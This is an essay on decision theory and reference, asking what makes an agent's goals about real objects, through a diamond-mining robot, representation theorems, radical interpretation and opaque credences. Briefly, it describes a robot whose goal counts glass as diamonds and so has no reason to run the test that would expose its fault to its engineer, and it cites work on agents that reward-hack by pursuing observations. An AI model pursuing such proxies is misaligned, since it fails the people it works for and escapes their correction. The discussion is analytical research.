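# Accurate external reference in decision theory: how an agent's goals can be about real objects such as diamonds

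## What decision theory assumes about outcomes

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is not certain what its choice will bring about. An agent here is anything that chooses based on beliefs and goals, such as a person, a firm, or a robot. The field's best-known rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is roughly the act whose possible results are best on average when each is weighted by how likely it is.

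The rule takes the agent's goal as given. An agent that wants diamonds starts with an internal scale that ranks results with more diamonds higher. But the scale is a pattern in a brain or a number in a computer's memory, so something has to make it about the crystals in the ground. Philosophers call this relation reference. An agent's goal has accurate external reference when it tracks the thing in the world that it was meant to be about. Textbook presentations of decision theory mostly pass over this relation, and examining the formalism shows where it is left out.

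### Acts, states and outcomes

The statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics* gave decision theory its standard form, illustrated it with an omelet. As Jeffrey retells it in *Savage's Omelet* (online 2022), five good eggs are already in the bowl and a sixth lies unbroken beside it. The cook's possible acts are to break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer first to inspect it, or throw it away. The states are the features of the situation that the cook does not control and may be unsure about, in this case whether the sixth egg is good or rotten. Each act combined with each state yields an outcome. For instance, breaking a rotten egg into the bowl yields no omelet and five wasted eggs.

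Savage's word for outcomes was "consequences", and his definition of an act is abstract: an act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state. *On rereading Savage*, a 2021 paper on his axioms, glosses a state as a description sufficient to compute the consequences of each act. Write $f(s)$ for the outcome of act $f$ in state $s$, $P(s)$ for the probability the agent gives to that state, and $u$ for the utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The expected utility of the act is then

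$$U(f)=\sum_i u(f(s_i))\,P(s_i)$$

and the agent should pick the act for which this sum is largest.

Utility numbers represent a person's preferences among gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone choosing a holiday who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. With Amsterdam set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok's utility is the chance of Cardiff at which she is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery between the other two. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok has utility 3/4.

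In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent acts as though she were maximizing the expected value of some utility function if and only if her preferences meet four conditions. They must be complete (she can compare any two lotteries), transitive (if B is at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A), continuous (no outcome is so bad that she would refuse every gamble containing it, however small its chance), and independent (mixing the same third prize into two lotteries never changes which she prefers). Savage derived both the utilities and the probabilities from preferences. The four conditions apply to any set of outcomes the agent can rank, whatever those outcomes are.

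### Savage's small worlds and Jeffrey's propositions

In Savage's decision theory, the agent is uncertain only about which state is actual. Given a state, she must know exactly which outcome each act produces. *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse*, which applies Savage's theory to quantum physics, treats any failure to meet this condition as a sign that the modeller set up the problem incorrectly. The outcomes must also specify everything that matters to the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of choosing between lemonade and cocoa for the weekend. Lemonade is better in hot weather, so "I drink lemonade" has no single utility, and the modeller has to replace it with "I drink lemonade in hot weather" and "I drink lemonade in cold weather".

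This causes some trouble for Savage's proof, which requires preferences over every function from states to outcomes, including an act that yields "lemonade in hot weather" when the weather is cold. Nobody can perform that act, and it is hard to see why anyone should have a preference about it. Describing outcomes in finer detail produces more of these nonsensical acts.

This assumption also limits where the theory applies. Savage held that the theory was valid only in what he called a small world. *Making decisions in large worlds*, which accepts this restriction, recounts how he used two proverbs to distinguish small worlds from large ones. In a small world, an agent can always look before it leaps, working out in advance what follows from each act in each state. In a large world, it can't work out everything in advance and has to cross some bridges when it comes to them. A prospector in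 unexplored country is in a large world, and so, presumably, is any machine sent to find things its designers have not listed.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey published a different framework in 1965. He dropped the division between acts, states and outcomes and made all of them propositions, which philosophers commonly treat as sets of possible worlds: the proposition that it rains is the set of all the worlds in which it rains. An act is just a proposition that the agent can make true. Utilities, which Jeffrey called desirabilities, attach to propositions of every kind, and the desirability of a proposition $p$ is an average over the different ways $p_i$ in which it could be true:

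$$Des(p)=\sum_i Des(p_i)\,P(p_i\mid p)$$

Suppose a prospector finds ten clear stones. Ten diamonds would be worth 10 to her and ten pieces of glass nothing, and she gives probability 0.4 to the stones being diamonds. "I have ten clear stones" then has desirability 4. Savage would have needed to split that description into finer possibilities before assigning it a utility, but Jeffrey can value it as it is, because its desirability already averages over those possibilities. However, preferences determine an agent's probabilities less fully in Jeffrey's theory than in Savage's. The same preferences can fit two probability functions that disagree even about which of two propositions is more likely.

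Jeffrey's version seems to settle the matter of reference at once. A desire that there be ten diamonds is a desire about diamonds, since the proposition is the set of worlds that contain them. On paper this is true, but only because the modeller wrote that proposition down. Nothing in the axioms explains why a given brain or machine has a desire with that content and not with the neighboring content that there be ten clear stones. (Whether the agent's choices could settle it is a separate question, since deviant readings of the same choices are easy to construct.)

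### A robot that mines diamonds

Suppose an engineer builds a robot to collect diamonds, meaning pieces of carbon whose atoms each bond covalently to four other carbon atoms. The robot has time to dig one shaft. Shaft A holds ten diamonds with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. Shaft B holds three diamonds with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. If utility is the number of diamonds brought up, the sums are

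$$U(A)=0.3\times 10=3 \qquad U(B)=0.8\times 3=2.4$$

and the robot digs shaft A.

Now suppose that the variable labelled "diamond" in the robot's memory also counts glass, and that shaft B holds, besides its possible diamonds, ten glass stones with probability 0.9. The robot's probabilities are all correct. Its calculation for shaft B becomes

$$U(B)=0.8\times 3+0.9\times 10=11.4$$

and it digs shaft B. On average the engineer receives 2.4 diamonds and nine pieces of glass, where shaft A would have given her 3 diamonds.

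The robot ranks gambles by their expected number of stones, so by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem its preferences satisfy the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. A money pump, the standard device for showing that incoherent preferences are costly, can't exploit it either. In a money pump, a trader leads an agent with circular preferences through a series of swaps and leaves it with what it started with, minus some cash. The robot has no circular preferences. It will keep trading one diamond for two glass stones because each trade leaves it with more stones, which it counts as a gain.

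To call its choice a mistake, one has to read more into the formula than is there. The ordinary reading bundles together three assumptions:

- the utility function is about the real outcome;
- the real outcome is among those that the agent's world model can represent;
- the act that the agent selects is the act that it performs.

The robot's world model and its utility function can fail separately. Let $d$ be the number of diamonds and $g$ the number of glass stones. The world model might keep the two counts apart while the utility function adds them, $u=d+g$. Then the model represents everything that matters, and only the utility function is wrong. Or the model might contain only a single count $n$ of clear stones. Then the robot cannot represent "ten pieces of glass and no diamonds", so even an engineer who knew exactly what she wanted could not score that outcome lower than ten diamonds.

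Decision theorists have studied the problem of incomplete lists of outcomes under the name "unawareness". An agent who suspects that her list is incomplete can set aside some probability for "something I have not thought of" and attach a rough value to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports one view that she should always set some aside. A robot built that way might treat an unfamiliar shaft with caution, but setting aside probability would not give it a reason to rank glass below diamonds once it had learned to tell them apart.

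### Selecting an act and performing it

The assumption that agents perform the acts they select is hard even to state properly, though it looks like the safest of the three. Schwarz (2020) shows this in *Objects of Choice*, where he asks what exactly an agent's options are.

If an agent's options are the acts it can perform, the way those acts are described matters, because some descriptions assume facts the agent doesn't know. Schwarz imagines a walker who finds a berry that might be a blueberry or a poisonous tutsan berry. It is in fact a blueberry, so eating it would be an act of eating a blueberry. But if "eat a blueberry" goes into the calculation as an option, the calculation leaves out the danger, because the probability of being poisoned given that one eats a blueberry is close to zero. The result would favor eating even if the walker were nearly sure that the berry was poisonous.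 Similarly, if the mining robot's options included "bring up ten diamonds from shaft A", that option would score a full 10 however unlikely the diamonds were.

So an option should not entail anything the agent is unsure of. This excludes nearly everything, including raising one's arms. A person might give some tiny probability to being a brain in a vat. Raising her arms entails that she has arms, and therefore that she is not a brain in a vat. If "raise my arms" is an option, then her wish not to be a brain in a vat absurdly becomes a reason to raise them.

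Moving to inner acts such as trying or deciding leaves similar problems, which Schwarz illustrates with a marksman borrowed from Jeffrey. An experienced marksman adjusts his posture to the wind and the quirks of his rifle, in effect choosing among thousands of configurations of torque in his joints. "Decide to shoot at the target" fits all of them equally well, while "decide on this exact set of torques" picks out one, but he has no idea that he is choosing under that description. He could also be unsure about what he has decided, just as he can be unsure about his arms.

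Jeffrey suggested that an agent chooses a gamble. In Schwarz's illustration, a robot that sends the command to move left might be choosing to move left with probability 0.8 and stay put with probability 0.2. If it then learns that the floor is probably slippery, both probabilities might become 0.5. But the robot needs some way to work out which gambles are available to it. If an engineer hard-coded the probabilities, the robot could not revise them.

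Schwarz's solution is to give each motor command $X$ a tag, $X^*$, in the agent's probability model. The tag does not describe the command or its effects. Choosing $X^*$ triggers $X$, and the agent learns from experience how probable various movements are given $X^*$, and under what conditions those movements fail to follow. Schwarz concedes that his theory does not cover cases where a demon would block a decision as the agent forms it, leaving her with a tag she cannot act on.

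This proposal is relevant here for its account of how a tag represents a command. Schwarz calls the relation "merely causal", meaning that choosing the tag reliably produces the command through some mechanism. A designer can install that mechanism because the tag and the command are both inside the machine. The variable "diamond" is also inside the machine, but diamonds are outside it, and whether a causal link could make the variable represent them is a question for theories of reference. Schwarz does not address that question. He remarks in a footnote that simplified descriptions of outcomes are "less innocent" than simplified descriptions of acts, and leaves this as a different topic.

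### False belief and misreference

The glass-counting robot differs from an agent that is merely wrong about the world, which decision theory handles quite well. Consider a second robot whose utility function tracks diamonds, $u=d$, but which is almost certain that the ten glass stones in shaft B are diamonds. It calculates an expected utility of just under 11.4 for shaft B and digs there too, so the two robots look the same from outside.

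They come apart when they learn something. Show both of them a reliable assay which proves that the ten stones are glass. The robot with the false belief updates its probabilities, its figure for shaft B falls to 2.4, and it goes to shaft A. The glass-counting robot accepts the same result, believes it completely, and carries on to shaft B. It was never wrong about what the stones were made of. (A robot that was absolutely certain of its false belief would be harder to correct, since the usual rule for updating cannot revive a possibility that already has probability zero. But that is a known problem about probabilities.)

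The difference also affects whether a robot has reason to run the assay. I. J. Good proved that an expected utility maximizer never loses by looking at free evidence before it acts. Suppose the diamond-tracking robot gives probability 0.5 to the ten stones being diamonds. Without a test, shaft B is worth $2.4+0.5\times 9=6.9$ to it, so it digs there. With a test, it can dig shaft B if the stones are diamonds and shaft A if they are glass, which is worth $0.5\times 11.4+0.5\times 3=7.2$ on average. The test is therefore worth 0.3 diamonds, and the robot should be willing to give up anything less than that to run it. For the glass-counting robot, shaft B scores 11.4 whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing and the robot has no reason to collect the one piece of evidence that would reveal the problem to its engineer.

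Decision theory can handle false belief but cannot express misreference, where a goal tracks something other than what it was meant to be about. A false belief is a mismatch between $P$ and the world, and the formalism can represent both the mismatch and its correction. To state that $u$ is about the wrong thing, one would need to compare it with what the goal was supposed to be about, which the formula does not include. One could try adding this by making the robot uncertain about what "diamond" in its instructions means and telling it to maximize whatever the engineer had in mind. That might well be a better robot, but its goal would now be about the contents of the engineer's mind, which raises the same question of whether the goal tracks what it was meant to.

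Besides pursuing the wrong kind of stone, an agent meant to pursue diamonds can end up pursuing its own observations. *irrationality as a defense mechanism for reward hacking*, a post from the MATS research program, describes an agent that is supposed to maximize the number of paperclips in the world but may instead represent its goal as observing that there are as many as possible. This danger is greater for agents that are part of the environment they act on, as in *Embedded Agency* (2019).

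Decision theorists have a well-developed worry that sounds similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* says that a good decision "aims for the good and not just signs of the good". The worry is about acts that are evidence of a good result but don't help cause it, and the remedy is to replace ordinary conditional probabilities with causal ones. This changes the probability term, so a glass-counting robot that reasoned impeccably about causes would still dig shaft B to cause more glass.

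### The reply that the theory only tests for consistency

A good reply is that expected utility theory was never designed to catch the robot's fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes it as a "minimal account of rationality", one that leaves aside which desires are appropriate. On this reading, a utility function summarizes preferences, as in the example of the three holidays, and cannot be aimed at the wrong thing. The robot likes glass as much as it likes diamonds. A person with the same tastes would dig the same shaft, and nobody would call her irrational. The engineer's disappointment does not make the robot irrational either.

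This seems right as a verdict on the robot's rationality, but it is less clear that a test of consistency can do without reference. Buchak (2009), in her review of José Luis Bermúdez's book *Decision Theory and Rationality*, discusses a surgeon who, while operating on a murderer, assigns different utilities to "the patient lives" and "the murderer lives". He is inconsistent only if the two phrases refer to the same outcome. If they are treated as different outcomes, his preferences are consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a general version of this worry: with enough freedom to redescribe outcomes, a theorist can make almost any pattern of choice consistent, so the test rules out very little. Some philosophers respond by restricting which differences between outcomes may count. Others accept the result and treat the theory as a way of organizing an agent's beliefs and desires, not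 as a standard she could fail.

This reply no longer works when someone has to build an agent. The engineer also faces a decision, in which the acts are the goals she could install and the outcomes are deliveries of diamonds. A robot that counts diamonds brings her 3 per dig on average, and a robot that counts clear stones brings her 2.4. The second robot's choices are rational by the formula, but by the same formula the engineer does better by 0.6 diamonds per dig with the first, so she has a reason to care what the variable in the robot's memory is about. To calculate that difference, she must already know what the variable is about. The formula requires this as an input, and she can't learn it from the fact that the robot satisfies every axiom.

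An adviser is in a similar position. Suppose a client says she wants diamonds but keeps coming home with glass. An adviser who infers her preferences only from her choices will send her to shaft B. To send her to shaft A, he has to take a view about what she means by "diamond", and that view does not follow from the axioms. Buchak points out that assessing an agent includes assessing how the agent set up the problem, and that on Bermúdez's picture the agent cannot use decision theory to deliberate about the setup. She suggests that a badly formulated problem may fall under "a different charge than decision-theoretic irrationality". That may be the right way to divide the subject, but the engineer and the adviser still need a theory of that other charge, beginning with an account of what would make the robot's variable, or the client's word, be about diamonds.

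## Whether choices reveal what preferences are about

The agent's behavior is an obvious place to look for that account. If a client repeatedly chooses diamonds over glass, at many prices and in many shops, it seems unreasonable to doubt that she wants diamonds. Decision theory appears to support this inference, because it has theorems for recovering an agent's beliefs and desires from her preferences.

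### What a representation theorem delivers

A representation theorem shows that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, there is a probability function and a utility function such that she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The strongest versions, such as Savage's, also show that the probability function is unique, and that the utility function is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit. Frank Ramsey's earlier theorem appeared in 1931, and Ethan Bolker proved a weaker one for Jeffrey's theory in 1966.

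The basic method is to measure beliefs and desires with bets. Suppose a prospector is indifferent between winning a diamond if it rains tomorrow and winning the same diamond if she draws a red ball from an urn in which 70 of the 100 balls are red. Her probability for rain must then be 0.7. Her choices among lotteries reveal her utilities, as in the example of the three holidays. Given enough such choices, an observer can infer the rest of her beliefs and desires.

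But by recording her choice as "a diamond if it rains", the observer has assumed that she thinks the bet pays out on rain and the prize is a diamond. If she actually wanted any clear stone, he will record her utility for clear stones as her utility for diamonds. Elliott (2021) argues in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation* that the theorems seem to settle an agent's beliefs and desires only because they represent her choices in a problematic way.

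In *Radical interpretation* (1974), David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and must work out from them what Karl believes and desires. Donald Davidson set a similar task in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), for a speaker whose language the interpreter does not understand. According to interpretationists, Karl has whatever beliefs and desires the correct interpretation gives him. A simple version of this view counts an interpretation as correct if it makes his choices rational given his evidence. If exactly one interpretation did so, Karl's choices would determine what his preferences are about.

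### A donor and a distant well

Suppose a donor can sign a check to a charity that promises to dig a well in a village she will never visit. On the natural reading of her psychology, she values the well at 10 and its absence at 0, and she thinks signing will get it dug with probability 0.8. Signing is then worth $0.8\times 10=8$. The best other use of her money is worth 5, so she signs.

On a rival reading, she has no interest in wells. She likes signing checks to charities, and the signing itself has a value of 8. Both readings predict that she will sign, and that she will keep signing until an alternative worth more than 8 comes along.

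Some donors may be like this, and an observer can test for it. He could tell a donor that the charity finishes only four in ten of its wells. If she wants the well, the value of signing falls to 4 and she keeps her money, but if she just likes signing, she signs anyway. He could also offer her, before she signs, a surveyor's report on whether the check would produce a well. A donor who wants the well would sign after a good report and spend the money elsewhere after a bad one, which is worth $0.8\times 10+0.2\times 5=9$ on average. She should therefore pay up to 1 for the report, whereas a donor who just likes signing should pay nothing for it, just as the glass-counting robot should pay nothing for its assay.

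If she pays, the rival reading seems refuted, but a theorist can still save it by making the value of signing depend on what the donor has heard.

| Situation | Well reading | Signing reading | Adjusted signing reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of signing with no further news | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Value after hearing that four wells in ten succeed | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Value after a good report | 10 | 8 | 10 |
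| Value after a bad report | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Most she would pay for the report | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The adjusted reading still contains no desire for a well, only desires about signatures and messages. The recipe for building it is general. For any act $a$ within the donor's reach and any evidence $e$ she might receive, let

$$v(a\wedge e)=10\times P(\text{well}\mid a\wedge e)$$

and then treat $v$ as what she basically cares about.

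A sharper test makes her choose between the well and good news about it. One contract guarantees the well, but she will later hear that the project failed. The other guarantees that there will be no well, but she will hear that the project succeeded. If she signs for the real well, she can't be after pleasant news. The theorist then replies that she assigns a value of 10 to signing a contract with that wording, whatever she hears afterward. Even if she flies to the village and drinks from the well, he can say that she values wells while she is standing next to them.

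Most people would object that the adjusted reading is just the well reading restated. It needs a new number for every message the donor could receive, while the well reading derives all these numbers from one utility and her probabilities. This simplicity is a good reason to believe the well reading, and people rely on similar reasons whenever they interpret one another. But the axioms do not include simplicity, and the donor's preferences satisfy them on both readings.

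### The bubble reading

*Representational Scepticism* (Williams 2016) builds on an argument that Lewis sketched in 1984 to develop a rival interpretation that is harder to dismiss as gerrymandered. Karl sees a pile of banknotes out of reach on the far end of a seesaw. He hits the near end, the notes fly up and he catches them. Presumably he wanted to be rich and believed that this would work. But he would also have hit the seesaw if he believed that the world behaves normally only within a few hundred miles of him, and wanted to be rich in a world like that. On this interpretation, he gives ordinary worlds almost no probability and does not care which of them is actual.

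To show that this works for every choice Karl could make, Williams sorts possible worlds into cells. Two worlds share a cell if neither Karl's immediate evidence nor his immediate acts would distinguish them. In Jeffrey's theory, an act's desirability is a weighted average of the desirabilities of cells. So if an interpreter moves probability and utility around inside a cell but keeps its total probability and average desirability fixed, every act keeps its value. Williams also proves that if two readings agree on the cells' probabilities and average desirabilities before Karl receives a piece of evidence, they agree on them afterward.

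Suppose, for example, that one of the donor's cells holds just two worlds. One contains the finished well, and she gives it probability 0.79 and utility 10. The other matches it in everything she will ever see or do but has only empty space beyond her surroundings, and she gives it probability 0.01 and utility 0. The cell has probability 0.80 and an average utility of $7.9/0.8=9.875$. Swapping the two worlds' numbers changes neither of these totals, so her choices stay the same. But on the new reading, she gives probability 0.79 to the world with nothing beyond her surroundings, and utility 0 to the world with the finished well. This reading uses as many numbers as the natural one, so the count gives no reason to reject it.

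Williams argues that the representation theorems don't rule this out, because they assume far more choices than anyone has. The theorems require preferences among arbitrary propositions, but nobody can choose whether a fly near Alpha Centauri keels over. Even if God offered the donor that choice, she would have to make it by telling God, which is an act inside her bubble.

The size of the bubble depends on what counts as seeing and doing. A stargazer's bubble covers vast distances if her evidence includes the stars themselves. If her evidence includes only patterns of color in her visual field, the bubble shrinks to her own mind, and on the bubble reading her desires are only about sensations and efforts of will.

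The argument does run into trouble with causal decision theory, which Lewis himself accepted. That theory divides the possibilities by facts that the act cannot affect, such as whether the world beyond the bubble is normal, and weights each division by its probability. Williams imagines someone deciding whether to announce a progressive tax. He gives probability 0.02 to there being hellfire outside his bubble, in which case everything is worth −100, and 0.98 to a normal world, in which announcing is worth 10 and keeping quiet is worth 0. Announcing is then worth $0.02\times(-100)+0.98\times 10=7.8$. Swapping the numbers of the two worlds in which he announces raises the probability of hellfire to 0.5, and the value of announcing falls to −45. Its advantage over keeping quiet falls from 9.8 to 5, so a penalty of 6 for announcing would stop him on the swapped reading but not on the original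 one.

A different swap avoids the problem. The interpreter exchanges all the probabilities and utilities of the two backgrounds, hellfire outside the bubble and the normal world. Announcing is worth 7.8 again. Under this interpretation, the man is almost certain that there is hellfire outside the bubble, and he values tax reform in that case as much as the original interpretation had him value it in the normal world.

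Williams does not think anyone is like this. He takes the result to show that something besides fit with choices and evidence must rule such readings out. It is fair to ignore the difference between two readings when they agree about every choice under every possible piece of evidence, since a bubble donor signs the same checks and the villagers get the same water. But an observer sees only some of an agent's choices, and readings that agree on those can disagree about others. The signing reading fitted everything the donor did until someone offered her a surveyor. An engineer who has only seen her robot dig in shafts without glass is in the same position.

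### Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's trilemma

Suppose we set the bubble aside and the interpreter somehow knows which propositions Karl's attitudes concern. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that the interpreter still cannot recover Karl's beliefs and desires. They are responding to an influential argument that uses representation theorems to show that the physical facts fix everything a person believes, desires and means. They argue that each existing representation theorem has at least one of three defects: it allows several incompatible interpretations (underdetermination), it requires preferences that nobody has (inapplicability), or it relies on facts that the interpreter could not learn from physical information (inaccessibility).

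Jeffrey's theory has fairly modest axioms, but preferences that satisfy them underdetermine probability and utility, fixing only their product for each proposition. Suppose a donation can lead to a well, no change, or theft. Here are two interpretations of the same donor.

| Outcome | Neutral reading: probability | Neutral reading: utility | Optimistic reading: probability | Optimistic reading: utility |
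|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 0.30 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| No change | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Theft | 0.30 | −1 | 0.15 | −2 |

On the optimistic reading, she thinks theft less likely but minds it more. Each outcome's probability times its utility is the same on both readings (0.3, 0 and −0.3), and so is the ranking of every combination of outcomes, including "a well or no change". But the readings differ on whether she thinks a well is more likely than no change. Multiplying each probability in the other reading by $1+c\,u$ and dividing each utility by the same factor gives the optimistic reading, where $u$ is the outcome's utility before the change and $c$ is 0.5 here.

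The recipe fails if her utilities have no upper or lower limit, because the factor then turns negative somewhere. But it seems implausible that a person needs unlimited desires to have any beliefs, and unbounded utilities lead to paradoxes of their own.

Savage's theory gives a single probability function, but only for an agent with preferences about impossible acts, such as one that yields "lemonade in hot weather" when the weather is cold. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu later showed that two acts that each have the same outcome in every state are enough. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that even this requirement is too strong. It implies that if Karl thinks a meteorite might kill everyone, there must be an act he expects to have exactly the same outcome whether the meteorite strikes or humanity lasts another 200,000 years.

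James Joyce and Richard Bradley both add something to Jeffrey's theory. Joyce adds basic facts about which of two propositions the agent finds more likely. These remove the underdetermination, but they are facts about Karl's mind, which is what the interpreter was trying to discover. Bradley adds preferences between conditionals, for example between learning that if dinner is chicken there will be white wine and learning that if it is beef there will be beer. An interpreter can watch Karl choose between chicken with wine and beef with beer, but no choice would reveal his preference between the two conditionals. (Neither theory was meant for radical interpretation, as Hattiangadi and Stefánsson acknowledge.)

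The trilemma leaves open the possibility of a better theorem, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think the prospects are poor, because the axioms would have to be weak enough for every believer to satisfy and strong enough to rule out all but one interpretation.

### Charity, natural properties and richer evidence

Interpretationists can also appeal to the principle of charity, under which an interpreter should prefer readings that make the agent reasonable or mostly right. This seems to count heavily against the bubble, since the donor has no good reason to think that the world stops at the horizon. It is less useful for distinguishing the neutral donor from the optimistic one, because either could be sensible.

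Charity is also hard to apply when the interpreter has only Karl's choices to work from. In Lewis's version, the interpreter gives Karl the beliefs that his evidence supports, so he has to know what that evidence is and what Karl believed before he received it. In Davidson's version, the interpreter chooses meanings that make as many as possible of the sentences Karl accepts true. But suppose that Karl accepts any sentence he finds more likely than not, and that his choices fit two probability functions, one giving two of his sentences 0.6 and 0.4 and the other giving them 0.4 and 0.6. Then his choices do not settle which sentence he accepts, and the interpreter could arrive at different meanings for his words depending on which function he uses. So the underdetermination that Hattiangadi and Stefánsson find in degrees of belief can make reference underdetermined too.

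Lewis himself responded that some properties are more natural than others and that, other things equal, thoughts are about the more natural ones. On this view, being a well is a better candidate for what the donor wants than being a well within a few hundred miles of her. This reply has some force against the bubble, and Williams is sympathetic to it, though he warns that it is hard to extend from words to thoughts. It doesn't help us choose between the neutral and optimistic readings, because neither probability function is more natural than the other.

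Another objection to the bubble appeals to richer evidence. Suppose a friend tells the donor that there is nothing beyond the horizon, and her experience of hearing this directly sets the probability of an empty world at 0.0001. Her evidence then distinguishes ordinary worlds from bubble worlds, so the two no longer share a cell and the swap is blocked. Williams allows for this possibility, but he thinks its defenders will have a hard time finding a theory of learning on which experience bears directly on such remote matters.

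### One stone under two names

Even when it is clear which object a preference concerns, the preference can depend on which name the agent uses for the object. Suppose a collector wants a diamond that old catalogues call the Halden. She owns a stone that her family calls Little Bear, not knowing that it is the Halden in a new setting. She values owning the Halden at 10 and owning Little Bear at 4. A dealer who knows the truth buys Little Bear from her for 5, then sells it back to her as the Halden for 9. She expects to gain 1 from each trade, but she ends up 4 poorer with the stone she started with.

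Both names refer to the stone, so her desires refer correctly, but she has failed to recognize the thing she wants. If someone proves to her that there is only one stone, she will correct her mistake at once, whereas the glass-counting robot would not. Until then, a decision theorist has two numbers to choose from when writing down her utility for owning that stone.

Mahtani (2024), in *The objects of credence*, argues that degrees of belief, or credences, depend on names in this way. In her example, Tom is confident that George Orwell is a writer but doubts that Eric Blair is, because he doesn't know they are the same man. She calls credence claims "opaque", meaning that swapping one name for another name of the same thing can make a true claim false. She argues from how people bet and choose, what omniscience would require, and how agents update their beliefs. She concludes that a credence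 is about an object under a designator, a name or description that picks the object out.

In *Precis of The Objects of Credence* (2024), she extends the point to the states, outcomes and acts in a decision table. The collector can then have two utilities without contradiction, but the person who draws up the table has to be careful about how he describes the outcomes. Mahtani shows this with two envelopes, one of which contains twice as much money as the other. A woman picks one at random and calls the amount in it $M$. The other envelope is equally likely to hold $2M$ or $0.5M$, so switching seems to be worth

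$$0.5\times 2M+0.5\times 0.5M=1.25M$$

and she should apparently switch. But a parallel argument that starts from the other envelope tells her to stay. The trouble is that "the amount in my envelope" picks out different sums in different states. If $x$ is the smaller amount, $M$ is $x$ in one state and $2x$ in the other, and both envelopes are worth $1.5x$ on average. Mahtani draws the lesson that decision theory needs a general restriction on which tables are acceptable.

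The same dependence affects choices on behalf of several people. Under the ex ante Pareto principle, a policy is better if it gives everyone better prospects. Suppose one policy pays 10 to the winner of a coin toss between Ann and Bob and nothing to the loser, while another pays each of them 4. Ann and Bob each expect 5 from the toss, so the toss is better by this principle. But if we designate the two people as "the winner" and "the loser", the toss is worse for the loser, who gets 0 instead of 4. Mahtani argues that the principle is incoherent as it stands because it doesn't specify how to designate the people whose prospects are compared.

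This conflicts with the view that the objects of belief are sets of possible worlds, which is how philosophers usually understand Jeffrey's propositions. On a standard account, a name picks out the same thing in every possible world where that thing exists. "The Halden" and "Little Bear" name the same thing, so on that account "I own the Halden" and "I own Little Bear" are the same set of worlds, and Jeffrey's formula gives them the same desirability.

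Fusco (2024), in *Diagonal decision theory*, defends sets of worlds with an idea from Robert Stalnaker. What a sentence expresses depends on what its words refer to, and that can vary from world to world. There are possible worlds in which the authors of the catalogues gave the name "Halden" to some other stone. In those worlds the sentence "Little Bear is the Halden" is false, and the collector can't rule them out. The diagonal proposition of a sentence is the set of worlds in which the sentence, spoken there, would be true. Fusco writes it with a dagger and puts it into the formula for expected utility:

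$$EU(A)=\sum_E Cr(\dagger E)\,Val(\dagger(A\wedge E))$$

Here $Cr$ is the agent's credence, $Val$ is her utility, and $E$ ranges over the states. The two sentences about the collector's stone now correspond to different sets of worlds and can have different utilities. The formula also gives $1.5x$ for both envelopes.

In *Replies to commentators* (2024), Mahtani doubts that this sort of ignorance is about words. Tom may know that "George Orwell" refers to that famous author and that "Eric Blair" refers to that customer in the café without knowing that they are the same man. Likewise, the woman with the envelope surely knows which envelope "the envelope I actually have" refers to, since she is holding it. This objection seems strong, because it would be odd to say that the collector, who has worn Little Bear for years, doesn't know what its name refers to.

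*Probabilistically coherent credences despite opacity* (List 2023) keeps the mathematics but redefines the worlds. Each world is built from a complete list of sentences that the agent cannot show to be inconsistent. The collector's worlds can then include one in which she owns Little Bear but not the Halden, although this is not really possible. Her probabilities obey the usual laws, and her two utilities attach to different sets of worlds. The drawback is that what a sentence expresses varies with what each agent has ruled out. Mahtani is sympathetic to the framework but asks how to translate between List's abstract sentences and English. Without a translation, the model does not determine which of the collector's two utilities belongs to the English sentence "she owns the Halden".

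## What makes an inner state refer to an outer object

Since an agent's choices fit more than one reading of its goals, most theories of reference also look at how its words and inner states connect to things in the world. Photographs depend on this kind of connection. A photograph of Judy is of her because she stood in front of the camera. Resemblance can't be the reason, since the photograph looks just as much like her identical twin, Trudy. The philosopher Dennis Stampe drew attention to such cases in 1977, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* credits his paper with setting the stage for later causal theories of how thoughts can be about things.

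### Causal chains and Twin Earth

In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), Saul Kripke gave a causal account of names, on which people give someone a name, others learn it from them, and each later speaker refers to that same person. On an older view, a name refers to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs about its bearer. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2024) illustrates the problem with the older view using Luke, a logic student who knows nothing about the mathematician Peano except one sentence he has read: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Gödel proved this, so Luke's only substantive belief about Peano fits Gödel. Yet when Luke repeats the sentence to a friend, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. On Kripke's account, this is because Luke got the name through a chain of speakers that goes back to the people who gave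 it to Peano.

Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that words for kinds of stuff work similarly. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a chemical called XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knew any chemistry, a woman on Earth and her counterpart could have had all the same beliefs about what they called "water". Even so, the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids the two communities had been using it for. The view that reference depends on such facts outside the speaker's head is called externalism.

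Speakers can also rely on experts. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and calls it a beech, she says something false, so her word "beech" must refer to beeches even though she could not pick one out.

However, causal history alone does not determine what a word refers to. Ostertag (2025) points out in *Language Models and Externalism* that every sample of water in the history of the word "water" also contained oxygen. The history explains why the word refers to H₂O and not XYZ, but not why it refers to H₂O and not oxygen. Likewise, whoever first held up a diamond and named it was also holding up carbon, a gem and a clear stone. Deferring to experts helps only a little, because chemists use "water" more or less strictly depending on the experiment.

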